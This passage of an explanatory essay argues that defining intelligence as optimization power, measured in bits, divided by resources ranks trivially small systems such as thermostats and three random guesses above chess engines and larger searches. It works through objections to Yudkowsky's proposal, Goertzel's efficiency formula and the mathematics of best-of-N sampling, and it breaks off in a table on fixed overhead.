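# Why Optimization-per-Unit-Resource Ratios Favor Trivially Small Systems

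## Measuring optimization in bits and dividing by resources

In the theory of artificial intelligence, optimization means steering events toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. A chess program does this on a board, an engineer does it when designing a car, and natural selection does it, without a mind, when it shapes an animal. In a series of blog essays in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and its risks, proposed a common scale for comparing such different processes, which measures optimization in bits, the unit of information theory. He then defined intelligence as the optimization a system achieves divided by the resources it uses. Readers began to dispute the division within a day, and Yudkowsky conceded much of what they said. But it is hard to give up the idea that intelligence has something to do with achieving a lot with few resources.

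### The bit measure

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering and a baseline. The preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better by the system's own standards. The baseline is a probability distribution over the outcomes that would occur if nothing were optimizing. When the set of outcomes is finite, the simplest baseline treats them all as equally likely, so probabilities can be calculated by counting outcomes.

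Take the outcome the system actually achieved. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their baseline probabilities to get a single number, p. Then

optimization power = log₂(1/p).

Suppose a system finds a solution so good that only one random pick in a million would match or beat it. Then p is 1/1,000,000, and the system has exerted log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9, bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky rounds this to 20 in *Optimization* (2008), the essay that first set out the scale. Each additional bit halves the probability that a random pick would do at least as well.

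The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements is a vehicle. Even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner almost always makes the car worse. The Corolla is therefore highly optimized, though not optimal, since a few arrangements would be faster or safer. Yudkowsky also imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives and is equally likely to be in either position. Forcing it to the right setting takes only one bit of optimization. The number of bits depends on how narrow a target the system hits, regardless of the stakes.

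The ranking of outcomes must be chosen independently of the result. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so an observer who chooses the goal after seeing the flips can find thirty bits of optimization in noise. To prevent this, Yudkowsky credits a system with a goal only when doing so shortens the observer's whole description of events, counting the statement of the goal.

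Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. It has not become a standard theory. Fifteen years later, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still reviewing rival proposals, in the hope that someone could do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more serious objection in a comment on *Optimization*. He pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space's structure leads the search away from it. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the point closest to the origin. Widening the range of allowed points or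 adding dimensions can make the space arbitrarily large without making the problem harder.

Yudkowsky answered that people were confusing the effort a problem seems to demand, the optimization power used to solve it, and the intelligence of the solver. The bit count measures only optimization power. This seems a fair defense of the measure, but the whole difficulty then lies in inferring intelligence from optimization power.

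### Why charge for resources

That step quickly goes wrong if resources aren't counted. Tim Tyler, also commenting on *Optimization*, observed that if one ignores evaluations, time and other resources, "the 'best' algorithm is usually an exhaustive search". An exhaustive search tries every candidate and keeps the best one, so it gets the highest score the problem allows without needing any insight.

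One answer to Tyler is to score a whole physical system, including its hardware and deadline. An exhaustive search of a large space then runs out of time and scores badly, as it should. But the same program now gets different scores with deadlines of ten minutes and ten years. The bits measure the program and its resource budget together, so anyone who wants to judge the program alone has to correct for the budget.

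Wealth raises the same difficulty. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* (apparently the economist Robin Hanson, judging from Yudkowsky's reply) objected that the measure did not distinguish intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the number of bits alone to equal intelligence, and that the next day's essay would address the difference.

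Natural selection seems to be the example that most influenced Yudkowsky. Its optimization power is enormous, since it has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build. But Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) puts the resources it used at 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and claims that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce things far superior to biology. A measure that rates evolution and the engineers equally ignores how efficiently each uses its resources.

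### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's remedy was to measure optimization power as before and then divide by the resources used. He proposed this in *Optimization* after describing a senior AI researcher who suggested rating a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought memory and processing power belong in the divisor because they are resources a system uses. Dividing by resources also addresses a reader's worry that a man who loses his limbs would become less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that if he still bent the world to his wishes, he must be very intelligent.

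As an alternative, the essay suggests measuring how much prior design work it takes to get the same result from equal or fewer resources. On the natural reading, more design work counts in a system's favor, because a machine that does as well with less is rarer and harder to build. But *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a discussion thread from a later group rereading of the essays, summarizes the proposal of 28 October 2008 as dividing by resources or by "the amount of prior optimization" done on the system, which would make more design work lower a system's score. Yudkowsky's later remarks fit the natural reading, on which the alternative is not a ratio.

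*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by calling intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", which makes breadth a requirement too. A domain is a kind of problem, such as chess or dam-building. Beavers build dams well and do little else, whereas people work in many domains and learn new ones. Breadth matters a great deal to what Yudkowsky meant, but the essays don't quantify it, so it is not part of the ratio and readers can overlook it.

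Yudkowsky was not firmly committed to dividing by resources. Hanson had objected at once that it made little sense and that an economist would use a production function, which relates output to inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, published the day after the proposal, Yudkowsky called the division "a very naive method" and "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to the resources used. His fallback was a partial ordering, in which one system outranks another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. This ordering handles the comparison between evolution and the engineers without any division. It cannot rank two systems with different resources unless the one with fewer also performs better. A single number is appealing because it ranks those pairs too. Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that a good definition should not give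 very high marks to something that could not build a wooden wagon, even if it wanted to and had hands.

### Leaving resources out

Legg's own definition, by contrast, ignores the resources an agent uses to choose its actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) measures the intelligence of any machine by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is a weighted sum of its performance over all environments that a computer program could describe. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more.

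*Universal Intelligence* deliberately leaves resource limits out of its definition of intelligence, arguing that adding them is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable fact about the world, every real agent's performance already reflects it, so the definition doesn't need to include it. If it is not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

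That dilemma applies to definitions that make scarcity a precondition of intelligence. It is not much of a problem for a ratio, because the new machines would still have a score. Their other example is a stronger objection to ratios. Suppose a rat had the learning and problem-solving abilities of a human. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller, yet the rat would score higher on a ratio with brain size in the denominator.

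Legg and Hutter describe the search for algorithms with the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of the field. This ratio is much like Yudkowsky's, but with intelligence as the numerator. On their view, a small system that uses few resources can, without contradiction, have an excellent ratio and very little intelligence.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence omits something essential, which is that real systems have limited resources. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite hardware, faces tasks that arrive at any moment and under time pressure, and cannot restrict what those tasks will be. Wang argues that every intelligence test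 has a time limit, explicit or implicit, and that people do not usually regard evaluating every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that underlies Legg and Hutter's measure, works roughly that way. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that a limited system does not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow, so the unlimited case may be a poor guide to the real one.

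Wang's point about tests is good, but it supports division less than it might seem to. A timed test gives every candidate the same number of minutes and compares their scores. It does not divide each score by the minutes used, so a candidate who answers one easy question in ten seconds and leaves does not come top. Wang also does not equate intelligence with efficiency, writing that in a stable environment a system with fixed, instinctive responses is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one. Someone can therefore insist that scarcity belongs in the definition of intelligence and still reject the ratio.

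### Average return, marginal return and brute-force search

The resource ratio is a system's optimization power divided by the amount it uses of one resource, such as evaluations (the number of candidates it tests), time, energy, memory, or code length. Any comparison must specify the resource, because the choice can change the result. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), suggested measuring an agent's optimization power as a rate in bits per second, but then noted that speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold would not make it intelligent. The speedup would multiply the calculator's optimization power per second by a billion but leave its optimization power per evaluation unchanged.

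The ratio of total optimization to total resources is an average return. A marginal return is the extra optimization a system gains from a little more of a resource, at a stated level of use. In Yudkowsky's example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their average returns are identical, yet Yudkowsky suspects that the 80-bit mind is better designed. The 40-bit mind might gain much less from a second trillion operations. If it reached only 44 bits, to use an invented figure, its average return would fall from 40 bits per trillion operations to 22, and its marginal return over the second trillion would be 4 bits. Yudkowsky's figures don't show how either mind would perform with the other's number of operations.

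Brute-force search tries candidates blindly and keeps the best. The following estimate of its returns is a rough derivation, not a published result. After n independent random tries, the best candidate is typically in about the top 1/n of the baseline distribution, so its optimization power is about log₂ n bits. Doubling n therefore adds one bit. A thousand tries yield about 10 bits and a million yield about 20, and the next bit takes another million tries.

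A system can have a high ratio of optimization to resources because it achieves more or because it is so small that it uses almost no resources, and the ratio does not distinguish between these cases. Taken literally, the ratio can therefore rank a thermostat or a three-line program above a chess engine or a person.

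## A thermostat compared with a chess engine

The five test systems below illustrate the reversal. Every figure comes from arithmetic on assumed settings, not from measurements or published results.

| Test system | Optimization power | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat, one decision | 1 bit | 1 |
| Thermostat, 10,000 decisions | 10,000 bits | 10,000 |
| Three random guesses | 1.58 bits | 3 |
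| A million random guesses | 19.9 bits | 1,000,000 |
| Chess engine, one game of 40 moves | at most about 205 bits | 4 billion |

A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heater on or off. One of the two positions is right, and a coin flip would pick it half the time, so p is 1/2 and the optimization power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The comparison counts as one evaluation. The probability that a coin gets 10,000 decisions right is 1/2^10,000, so the thermostat gets 10,000 bits for 10,000 evaluations. The two guessing systems use brute-force search, so the log₂ n estimate gives them log₂ 3 and log₂ 1,000,000 bits.

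Suppose a chess engine has about 35 legal moves in each position and always picks the best one. A player moving at random would pick the same move one time in 35, so each move counts as log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits, of optimization, and a game of 40 moves counts as about 205 bits. This is an upper limit, because the figure drops if several moves are equally good or the engine misses the best one. It drops a lot if only winning matters, since many different sequences of moves can win. If the engine examines 100 million positions before each move, it makes 4 billion evaluations in the game.

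The thermostat's resource ratio is therefore 1 bit per evaluation, whether it makes one decision or 10,000. The engine's is 205 divided by 4 billion, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Taken literally, the definition makes the thermostat about 20 million times as intelligent as the chess engine.

Changing the assumptions doesn't help the engine much. The thermostat's 10,000 bits is also a generous estimate, because many on-off sequences would keep a room comfortable. But if only one decision in ten mattered, the thermostat would still get 0.1 bits per evaluation, about two million times the engine's figure. A player can get at most 205 bits from the game, so anyone who looks at more than 205 positions, or about five a move, gets less than 1 bit per evaluation. A person who considered ten positions a move and always found the best move would get about half the thermostat's original ratio.

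A player who saw the best move at a glance, with one evaluation per move, would get 5.13 and beat the thermostat. So the ratio doesn't penalize good chess as such. It penalizes searching for good moves, which is how nearly everyone plays. (One glance by such a player would also involve far more work than one temperature reading, so counting elementary operations instead of evaluations would probably put the thermostat back in front.)

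Measuring optimization per second instead can reverse the order. If the engine takes one second a move, it achieves about 5.1 bits per second, while a thermostat that makes one decision a minute achieves 0.017. But Richard Kennaway objected to rewarding speed alone when discussing a desk calculator in MinibearRex's thread, and his objection applies here too. A thermostat circuit running a thousand times faster, so that it could control a thousand times as many rooms, would achieve about 17 bits per second, more than the engine, without being any cleverer.

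### Is a thermostat an optimizer?

It is hard to defend the ratio by saying that it doesn't apply to thermostats, because a thermostat steers in Yudkowsky's sense. He distinguished steering from mere motion by comparing a tiger with an asteroid. A tiger follows a person who dodges, whereas an asteroid nudged off its path doesn't correct its course. A thermostat is a very limited device, but it also corrects for disturbances. If someone opens a window and the room cools, it turns on the heater.

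A more precise test is Yudkowsky's rule that a goal must shorten the description of events. Suppose that stating the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees takes 200 bits (an invented figure). Recording a single "on" or "off" decision takes only one bit, so including the goal would make the description longer. Recording 10,000 decisions one by one takes 10,000 bits, but an observer who already has the temperature readings can replace the list with the 200-bit goal. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in a comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that with only one problem, stating the goal may save little over stating the output.

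Under this rule, the thermostat making 10,000 decisions clearly counts as an optimizer, while the one making a single decision does not. Both have a resource ratio of 1, so the defense removes only the single-decision thermostat from the ranking and leaves the other with a ratio 20 million times the chess engine's.

### Does breadth exclude it?

The full definition was efficient *cross-domain* optimization, and a thermostat works in only one domain. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of an online book about AI that adopts the definition, argues that much more impressive machines also fail this condition. IBM's Watson beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and WolframAlpha answers questions by calculation, but either would be helpless if dropped in a lake or left to find its own electricity.

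The breadth condition excludes both the thermostat and the chess engine. Yudkowsky grouped Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, with bees and beavers as narrow specialists. So breadth can't explain why the engine should rank above the thermostat, though it might explain why a person should.

Even that depends on what breadth requires. If it means handling many kinds of problem, a bundle of small scripts may qualify. One such bundle could combine 50 devices as simple as the thermostat, for controlling lights, watering plants, locking doors and so on, with a switchboard that identifies the kind of problem using six yes-or-no comparisons, which is enough to separate 64 kinds. Each decision would then take seven evaluations and yield 1 bit, for a ratio of 0.14, nearly three million times the chess engine's. Among the five test systems, the guessers are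 the broadest, because anyone who can recognize a better result can make three blind guesses at a chess move, a drug molecule or a wagon design and keep the best.

Yudkowsky clearly meant more than this. He expected an intelligent system to cope with problems it had not seen before, and people do so by learning new domains, which the bundle can't do. The bundle would also fail his wooden-wagon test. A rule requiring learning would exclude the bundle, though not obviously the guessers, which need no learning to try something new. But such a rule tests what a system can do, and it is applied before optimization is divided by resources. Among the systems that pass, the ratio would still favor those that use the fewest resources.

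### Resources needed for the task

The case for dividing by resources is strongest when the resources come from luck. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, which would make that person more powerful but hardly more intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and someone replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Dividing by the resources a head of state commands would lower those scores.

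Dividing by resources can also lower scores too far. In an online discussion of the definition, one participant objected that having so much money that more would hardly help doesn't make a person stupider. Another replied that only the resources needed to complete the task count, so someone who can solve a problem for 5 dollars can still do so after receiving a million. The objector accepted this, and the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also refers to resources "needed".

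This is a good reply about idle resources, since a chess engine shouldn't score worse just because its computer has a large empty disk. But the engine's 4 billion evaluations aren't idle, because it would generally play worse without them.

Dividing by resources makes sense when the task stays the same. If two systems reach the same result, worth B bits, using resources R₁ and R₂, their ratios are B/R₁ and B/R₂, and the system that uses less always ranks higher, whatever B is. An engine that found the same 40 moves while examining 10 million positions a move would have ten times the ratio of the original engine, which would correctly reflect its greater efficiency. The thermostat also rightly ranks above a chess engine adapted to control the heater with more resources. But the thermostat can't win at chess with any amount of resources, so on that task it has no result to divide.

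The same result has to mean the same task, not just the same number of bits. Bits from easy, separate decisions add up, so a thermostat matches the chess engine's 205 bits after 205 decisions and has nearly fifty times as many after 10,000, but neither set of decisions is comparable to playing a strong game of chess.

The ratio becomes misleading when it compares systems that achieve different amounts. The system that achieves less will still rank higher if its resource use is smaller by a larger factor. For each decision, the engine achieves about five times as much as the thermostat but uses 100 million times as many evaluations. The factor of five barely affects the ranking, which depends almost entirely on how few evaluations each system uses.

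*Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* describes intelligence as a power that resources amplify. This would justify dividing optimization power by resources if the amplification were proportional, so that a fixed ratio times the resources gave the optimization power. The thermostat's optimization power does not grow this way. If the thermostat used the chess engine's 100 million evaluations for a single heater decision, multiplying them by its ratio of 1 would give 100 million bits, but it would actually read the temperature 100 million times and still get 1 bit.

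Spending the extra evaluations on extra thermostats, as a defender of the ratio could suggest, would not win a game of chess. Four billion thermostats, each making one decision, would produce 4 billion bits, but they would only keep many rooms comfortable. Yudkowsky raised a related problem in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, noting that division suits fungible things, whose units can replace one another. Computing time is fungible, but its products often are not. Two copies of the same file, for example, are worth about as much as one.

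Engineers see the same effect in strength-to-weight ratios. *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* compares a harpy eagle, which can lift more than three-quarters of its body weight, with a Boeing 747 freighter, and suggests that insects probably do better than either. Small things are relatively stronger because of the physics of materials, so a high ratio is little evidence of good design. By the standard rough derivation, strength grows with the square of an animal's length and weight with the cube, so strength per unit of weight is inversely proportional to length. If an ant that could lift twenty times its weight were a thousand times longer, it could lift only a fiftieth of its weight. Comparing an ant's ratio with an elephant's would therefore mostly measure their difference in size.

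### The supercomputer and the phone

A commenter on the original proposal gave Yudkowsky a counterexample that may be more convincing to anyone who finds the thermostat too silly. One AI runs on a supercomputer and thinks like a third-grader. Another runs on a phone, uses a thousandth of the resources and thinks like a second-grader. The commenter argued that people would still call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent. Efficiency differs from power, as it does in heat engines, and people ordinarily use "intelligence" to mean power.

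Neither defense of the ratio applies to this example, because both systems are plainly optimizers with a schoolchild's breadth. To equal the phone's ratio, the supercomputer would need a thousand times the phone's achievement. If we count second grade as 2 and third grade as 3, purely for illustration, the phone's ratio is about 670 times the supercomputer's.

Some evidence supports the commenter's view of the word "intelligence". Another reader checked Shane Legg's catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence and found only two that mention resources, one by Pei Wang and one by Ray Kurzweil. A third reader pointed out that computer Go contests let people bring their own hardware and give little extra credit for winning on a weak machine such as an Apple II.

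Intuition can also favor taking resources into account. In the online discussion of the definition, a participant imagined a giant lookup table that lists the right response to every possible situation. It would solve problems as well as any agent, but the participant hesitated to call anything so wasteful intelligent. A critic replied that the table was physically impossible, because after a single frame of video it would need something like 256^1,000,000 entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ particles. The critic added that if such a table could cure cancer and prove astonishing theorems, it would be fair to call it extremely intelligent.

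Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter, since Yudkowsky was looking for the wisest meaning of the word, not the most common one. The thermostat shows that a high ratio doesn't guarantee that a system will perform well with more resources. A defender of the ratio could say that the phone's program is the cleverer one and would far outperform the third-grader if it ran on the supercomputer. Perhaps it would, but the program's high ratio isn't enough to show this.

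### Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence

The informal ratio has a more developed relative. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, extended Legg and Hutter's measure in two steps. The first, pragmatic general intelligence, averages an agent's performance over environments and goals, weighted by how much each matters in practice. The second, *efficient* pragmatic general intelligence, also divides by the computational resources the agent uses. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the OpenCog system, restated the formula in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). With some subscripts removed, it is

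Π_Eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(T) · η(Q) · V / Q.

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ, goal g, time span T and amount of resources Q. V is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing that goal in that environment over that time. The weights ν and γ give the importance of the environment and of the goal within it. The factor τ is 1 if the time span suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on that goal. Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into the single number Q.

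This formula has the same bias toward tiny systems as Yudkowsky's ratio, even though it measures reward instead of bits and accounts for breadth by summing over many goals. As an invented example, suppose a tiny program earns the full reward of 1 on goals that carry a thousandth of the total weight and nothing on the rest, using 1 unit of resources on each goal. A general agent earns 0.9 on every goal, using 1,000 units on each. The tiny program scores 0.001 and the general agent scores 0.0009, so the formula ranks the tiny program higher.

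Goertzel's formula has one advantage: it divides reward by resources separately for each goal before summing. If controlling a heater and winning at chess are equally weighted goals, each with a reward of 1, a thermostat that uses 1 unit scores 0.5. An agent that also controls the heater with 1 unit, and wins at chess using 4 billion, scores 0.5 plus about a ten-billionth. Learning chess therefore raises the agent's score very slightly, whereas dividing total reward by total resources would have cut it to almost zero. But the agent has to match the thermostat at controlling the heater. A person who spent ten units deciding about the heater would score about 0.05 on that goal, and winning at chess with 4 billion units would add far too little to make up the difference.

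The formula can also give an agent a higher score for giving up early. It multiplies V, the agent's average reward on a goal, by the average of 1/Q, which depends mostly on the attempts that use the fewest resources. Suppose an agent always uses a million units and always earns a reward of 1. On a single goal with a weight of 1, it scores one millionth. If it instead gives up half the time, after 1 unit and with no reward, its average reward falls to 0.5, but the average of 1/Q rises to about 0.5, so its score rises 250,000-fold, to about 0.25. Dividing each reward by the resources used in that attempt would remove this flaw, but the tiny program would still outrank the general agent.

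Goertzel's measure is in one respect more prone to favoring trivial systems than Yudkowsky's. Optimization power counts only improvement over what would happen anyway, whereas V includes any reward that an environment gives an agent that does nothing. Such an agent uses almost no resources, so its score can be very large. Goertzel requires Q to be positive, and setting a minimum for Q would keep the score finite, but the do-nothing agent could still rank above agents that work for their rewards.

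*The General Theory of General Intelligence* suggests instead treating low use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives alongside achieving goals. One system then outranks another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This is called Pareto comparison and is close to Yudkowsky's partial ordering. The thermostat uses fewer resources, but it can't play chess, so neither system outranks the other.

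## Random guessing: why the ratio prefers three tries to a million

Three random guesses and a million random guesses can address the same problem by the same unskilled method, so that only the number of tries differs. The million guesses almost always find a much better answer, yet their resource ratio is about 26,500 times lower. A defender of the ratio could blame the odd result for a thermostat and a chess engine on how different their jobs are, but that explanation doesn't apply here.

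The bit measure is also best justified for random guessing, which is a selection process. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on kinds of optimizer, distinguishes a selection process, which tries out candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one, from a controller such as a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path. An observer can measure a selection process by comparing its output with a randomly chosen candidate, but has to imagine the paths a controller didn't take in order to measure it.

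People who work with language models routinely use this kind of search, which they call best-of-N sampling. The model generates N responses to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, note that additional responses have diminishing returns.

### Bits per draw

By the rough estimate, n random draws yield log₂ n bits. Each draw uses one evaluation, so the resource ratio is log₂ n divided by n. This ratio and the ones that follow are derived from the definitions, not taken from published results.

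| Draws | Bits | Bits per draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.528 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 0.00002 |

Three draws win narrowly. To see why no larger number can beat three, compare n draws with n + 1. The extra draw raises the ratio only if

log(n + 1)/(n + 1) > log(n)/n.

Multiplying both sides by n(n + 1) and removing the logarithms turns this into (n + 1)ⁿ > nⁿ⁺¹. The condition holds at n = 2, where 3² = 9 and 2³ = 8, but fails at n = 3, where 4³ = 64 and 3⁴ = 81. Dividing both sides by nⁿ gives (1 + 1/n)ⁿ > n. The left side is always less than e, about 2.718, so the condition fails for every n from 3 upward and the ratio keeps falling.

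Skill does little to offset this. Suppose a more skilled searcher gets twice as many bits as a blind one from any given number of draws. After a million draws it has about 40 bits, which a blind searcher would need about a trillion draws to match. Its ratio of bits to draws is still about 13,000 times lower than that of three blind guesses. To match their ratio, it would need about 528,000 bits from its million draws.

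Dividing by the number of trials does stop exhaustive search from coming out on top, but it overcorrects, since the trials grow so much faster than the bits. (Charging for log₂ n instead of n would put all the blind searchers level.)

### The exact average

The log₂ n figure is an estimate, and the exact average makes the ratio look worse. As before, p is the share of the baseline distribution that does at least as well as the outcome found. If there are no ties, a random draw is equally likely to have any p between 0 and 1, and its score is log(1/p). Natural logarithms make the sums simpler and give scores in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

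A single draw scores about 1.44 bits on average. Half the time its p is between 1/2 and 1, so it scores between 0 and 1 bit. A quarter of the time it scores between 1 and 2 bits, an eighth of the time between 2 and 3, and so on. If every score is rounded down, the average is 0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 + ..., which is 1 bit. The fractions lost in rounding add about 0.44 bits. The exact average, from calculus, is 1/ln 2 bits, or 1 nat.

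Now add more draws. The nth draw is the best so far with probability 1/n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. USC's *About Harmonic Numbers* (2023) uses this fact to show that the expected number of record-breaking draws among the first n is

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n,

which mathematicians call the nth harmonic number.

Each record raises the best score by 1 nat on average. Suppose the best draw so far has p = 1/8. A draw that beats it is equally likely to have any p between 0 and 1/8, so its p is 1/8 times a fresh random fraction. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the new score is the old score plus the score of one blind draw, which averages 1 nat. The same holds for any previous best, so the best of n draws has an expected score of H(n) nats.

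| Draws | Average bits | Bits per draw | Bits per draw, after subtracting one blind draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.443 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 1.082 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.882 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 0.751 | 0.391 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 0.0106 | 0.0092 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

A single draw now has the highest ratio, even though making one guess and accepting the result is not optimization. H(n)/n is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/n, and each new term is smaller than all the earlier ones, so it lowers the average.

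It seems fair to subtract the 1.44 bits that a blind draw scores on average, since they arise only because an outcome picked at random is usually better than some of the alternatives. In nats, the ratio becomes (H(n) − 1)/n, and the peak returns to three draws. Going from n draws to n + 1 adds 1/(n + 1) to the numerator, which raises the ratio only if 1/(n + 1) > (H(n) − 1)/n, or n/(n + 1) > H(n) − 1. This holds at n = 2, where the two sides are 0.67 and 0.5, but fails at n = 3, where they are 0.75 and 0.83. It also fails for every n from 4 on, because the left side stays below 1 and the right side is above it.

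Changing the measure of achievement moves the ratio's peak only slightly. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best of n responses beats a single fresh response at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Dividing this bound by n gives 1/(n + 1), which is highest at n = 1. If the 1/2 that a single response achieves by chance is subtracted before dividing, the ratio peaks at 1/12, for both two and three responses.

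Researchers also measure how far best-of-n sampling shifts a model's outputs away from its usual ones, often with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. Divided by n, the number of draws, this formula peaks at n = 5. But Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the true shift and can be far too high when there are few possible outcomes. In their example with two equally likely outcomes, the true shift never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

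The same thing happens to optimization power when outcomes tie. With two equally likely outcomes, the best of n draws averages 1 − 1/2ⁿ bits. One draw averages half a bit, two average three-quarters, and all further draws together add less than a quarter, so a single draw has the highest ratio here too.

### Diminishing returns in general

If achievement starts at zero and has diminishing returns, achievement divided by resources falls as resources grow. The smallest system therefore has the highest ratio, whether or not it works by guessing.

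To see this, imagine a graph with resources along the bottom and achievement up the side. A system's resource ratio is the slope of the straight line from the origin to its point on the curve. Pick a large system that uses resources R and achieves A(R), and a smaller one that uses r and achieves A(r). Then draw the straight line, or secant, from the start of the curve to the large system's point. Diminishing returns mean that the curve gets steadily less steep, so it bulges above the secant in between. At r, the secant has climbed to (r/R) × A(R), and the curve is higher:

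A(r) > (r/R) × A(R).

Dividing both sides by r gives A(r)/r > A(R)/R, so the smaller system has the higher ratio.

The proof needs the curve to start at zero because the secant's slope equals the large system's ratio only if the secant begins at the origin. If the curve starts above zero, the ratio favors small systems even more, since a system that does almost nothing gets an enormous ratio, as with the do-nothing agent in Goertzel's formula. The result can fail if the curve starts below zero or stays flat at zero for a while.

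Diminishing returns put the curve above the secant. With constant returns the two coincide, and the ratio is the same at every size. The thermostat has constant returns, so it scores 1 bit per evaluation whether it makes one decision or 10,000.

The zero start also explains why the ratio peaks at one draw in one calculation and at three in another. H(n) is zero for zero draws and each draw adds less than the last, so the proof applies and the ratio is highest at one draw. With log₂ n or H(n) − 1, the first draw uses an evaluation but adds no optimization, which moves the peak to three draws. If the first draw were not counted as an evaluation, the peak would return to the smallest possible search, which makes one extra draw.

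Elapsed time can grow more slowly than the number of draws, because a computer can generate many responses at once, and a batch then takes only as long as its slowest response. If response times follow an exponential distribution (a common simplifying assumption), the average time for a batch of n is H(n) times the average time for one response, by a formula in *Class FJ_xmaxKt*, a documentation page for the LINE Solver modeling software. The best of n responses also scores H(n) nats on average, so average score divided by average time is the same for one response as for a million, provided the hardware can run a million at once. The ratio stays constant only because it doesn't count hardware as a resource.

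Diminishing returns seem to be common in practice. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in several fields where a program can check answers, the share of problems a language model solves at least once grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems with one sample and 5 percentage points more with each doubling. With 1,024 samples it solves 70%, but its score per sample has dropped from 20 points to about 0.07. The survey adds that a system may generate a correct answer without selecting it. Real best-of-N sampling can therefore do worse than the calculations above, which assume that the searcher always recognizes its best draw.

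Anyone who chose N to maximize the win-rate ratio would sample only once. Jacobson and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for each response and each second of waiting, and keep sampling only while the expected improvement exceeds the added penalty. One of their examples uses a penalty of about 0.0003 per response, on a scale where the win rate runs from 0 to 1. If waiting time is ignored, a simple calculation (not theirs) gives 55 responses as the best size for a single batch. This number depends on the penalty, so it measures how much search is worthwhile rather than how intelligent the searcher is.

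### Fixed overhead and slow starts

Most real systems use resources before doing anything useful, such as when loading a program or powering up a processor. Suppose a guesser uses a fixed amount of resources, equal to F evaluations, before its first draw. Its ratio becomes (log₂ n)/(n + F), so even a tiny search has a denominator greater than F.

At the peak, the next draw must add exactly as much per evaluation as the average so far. If it added more, another draw would raise the ratio, and if it added less, the guesser should have stopped sooner. In nats, the slope of ln n is 1/n, so at the peak 1/n = ln n/(n + F). Rearranging gives

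n ln n − n = F.

| Fixed overhead, in evaluations | Draws with the highest ratio |
| --- | --- |
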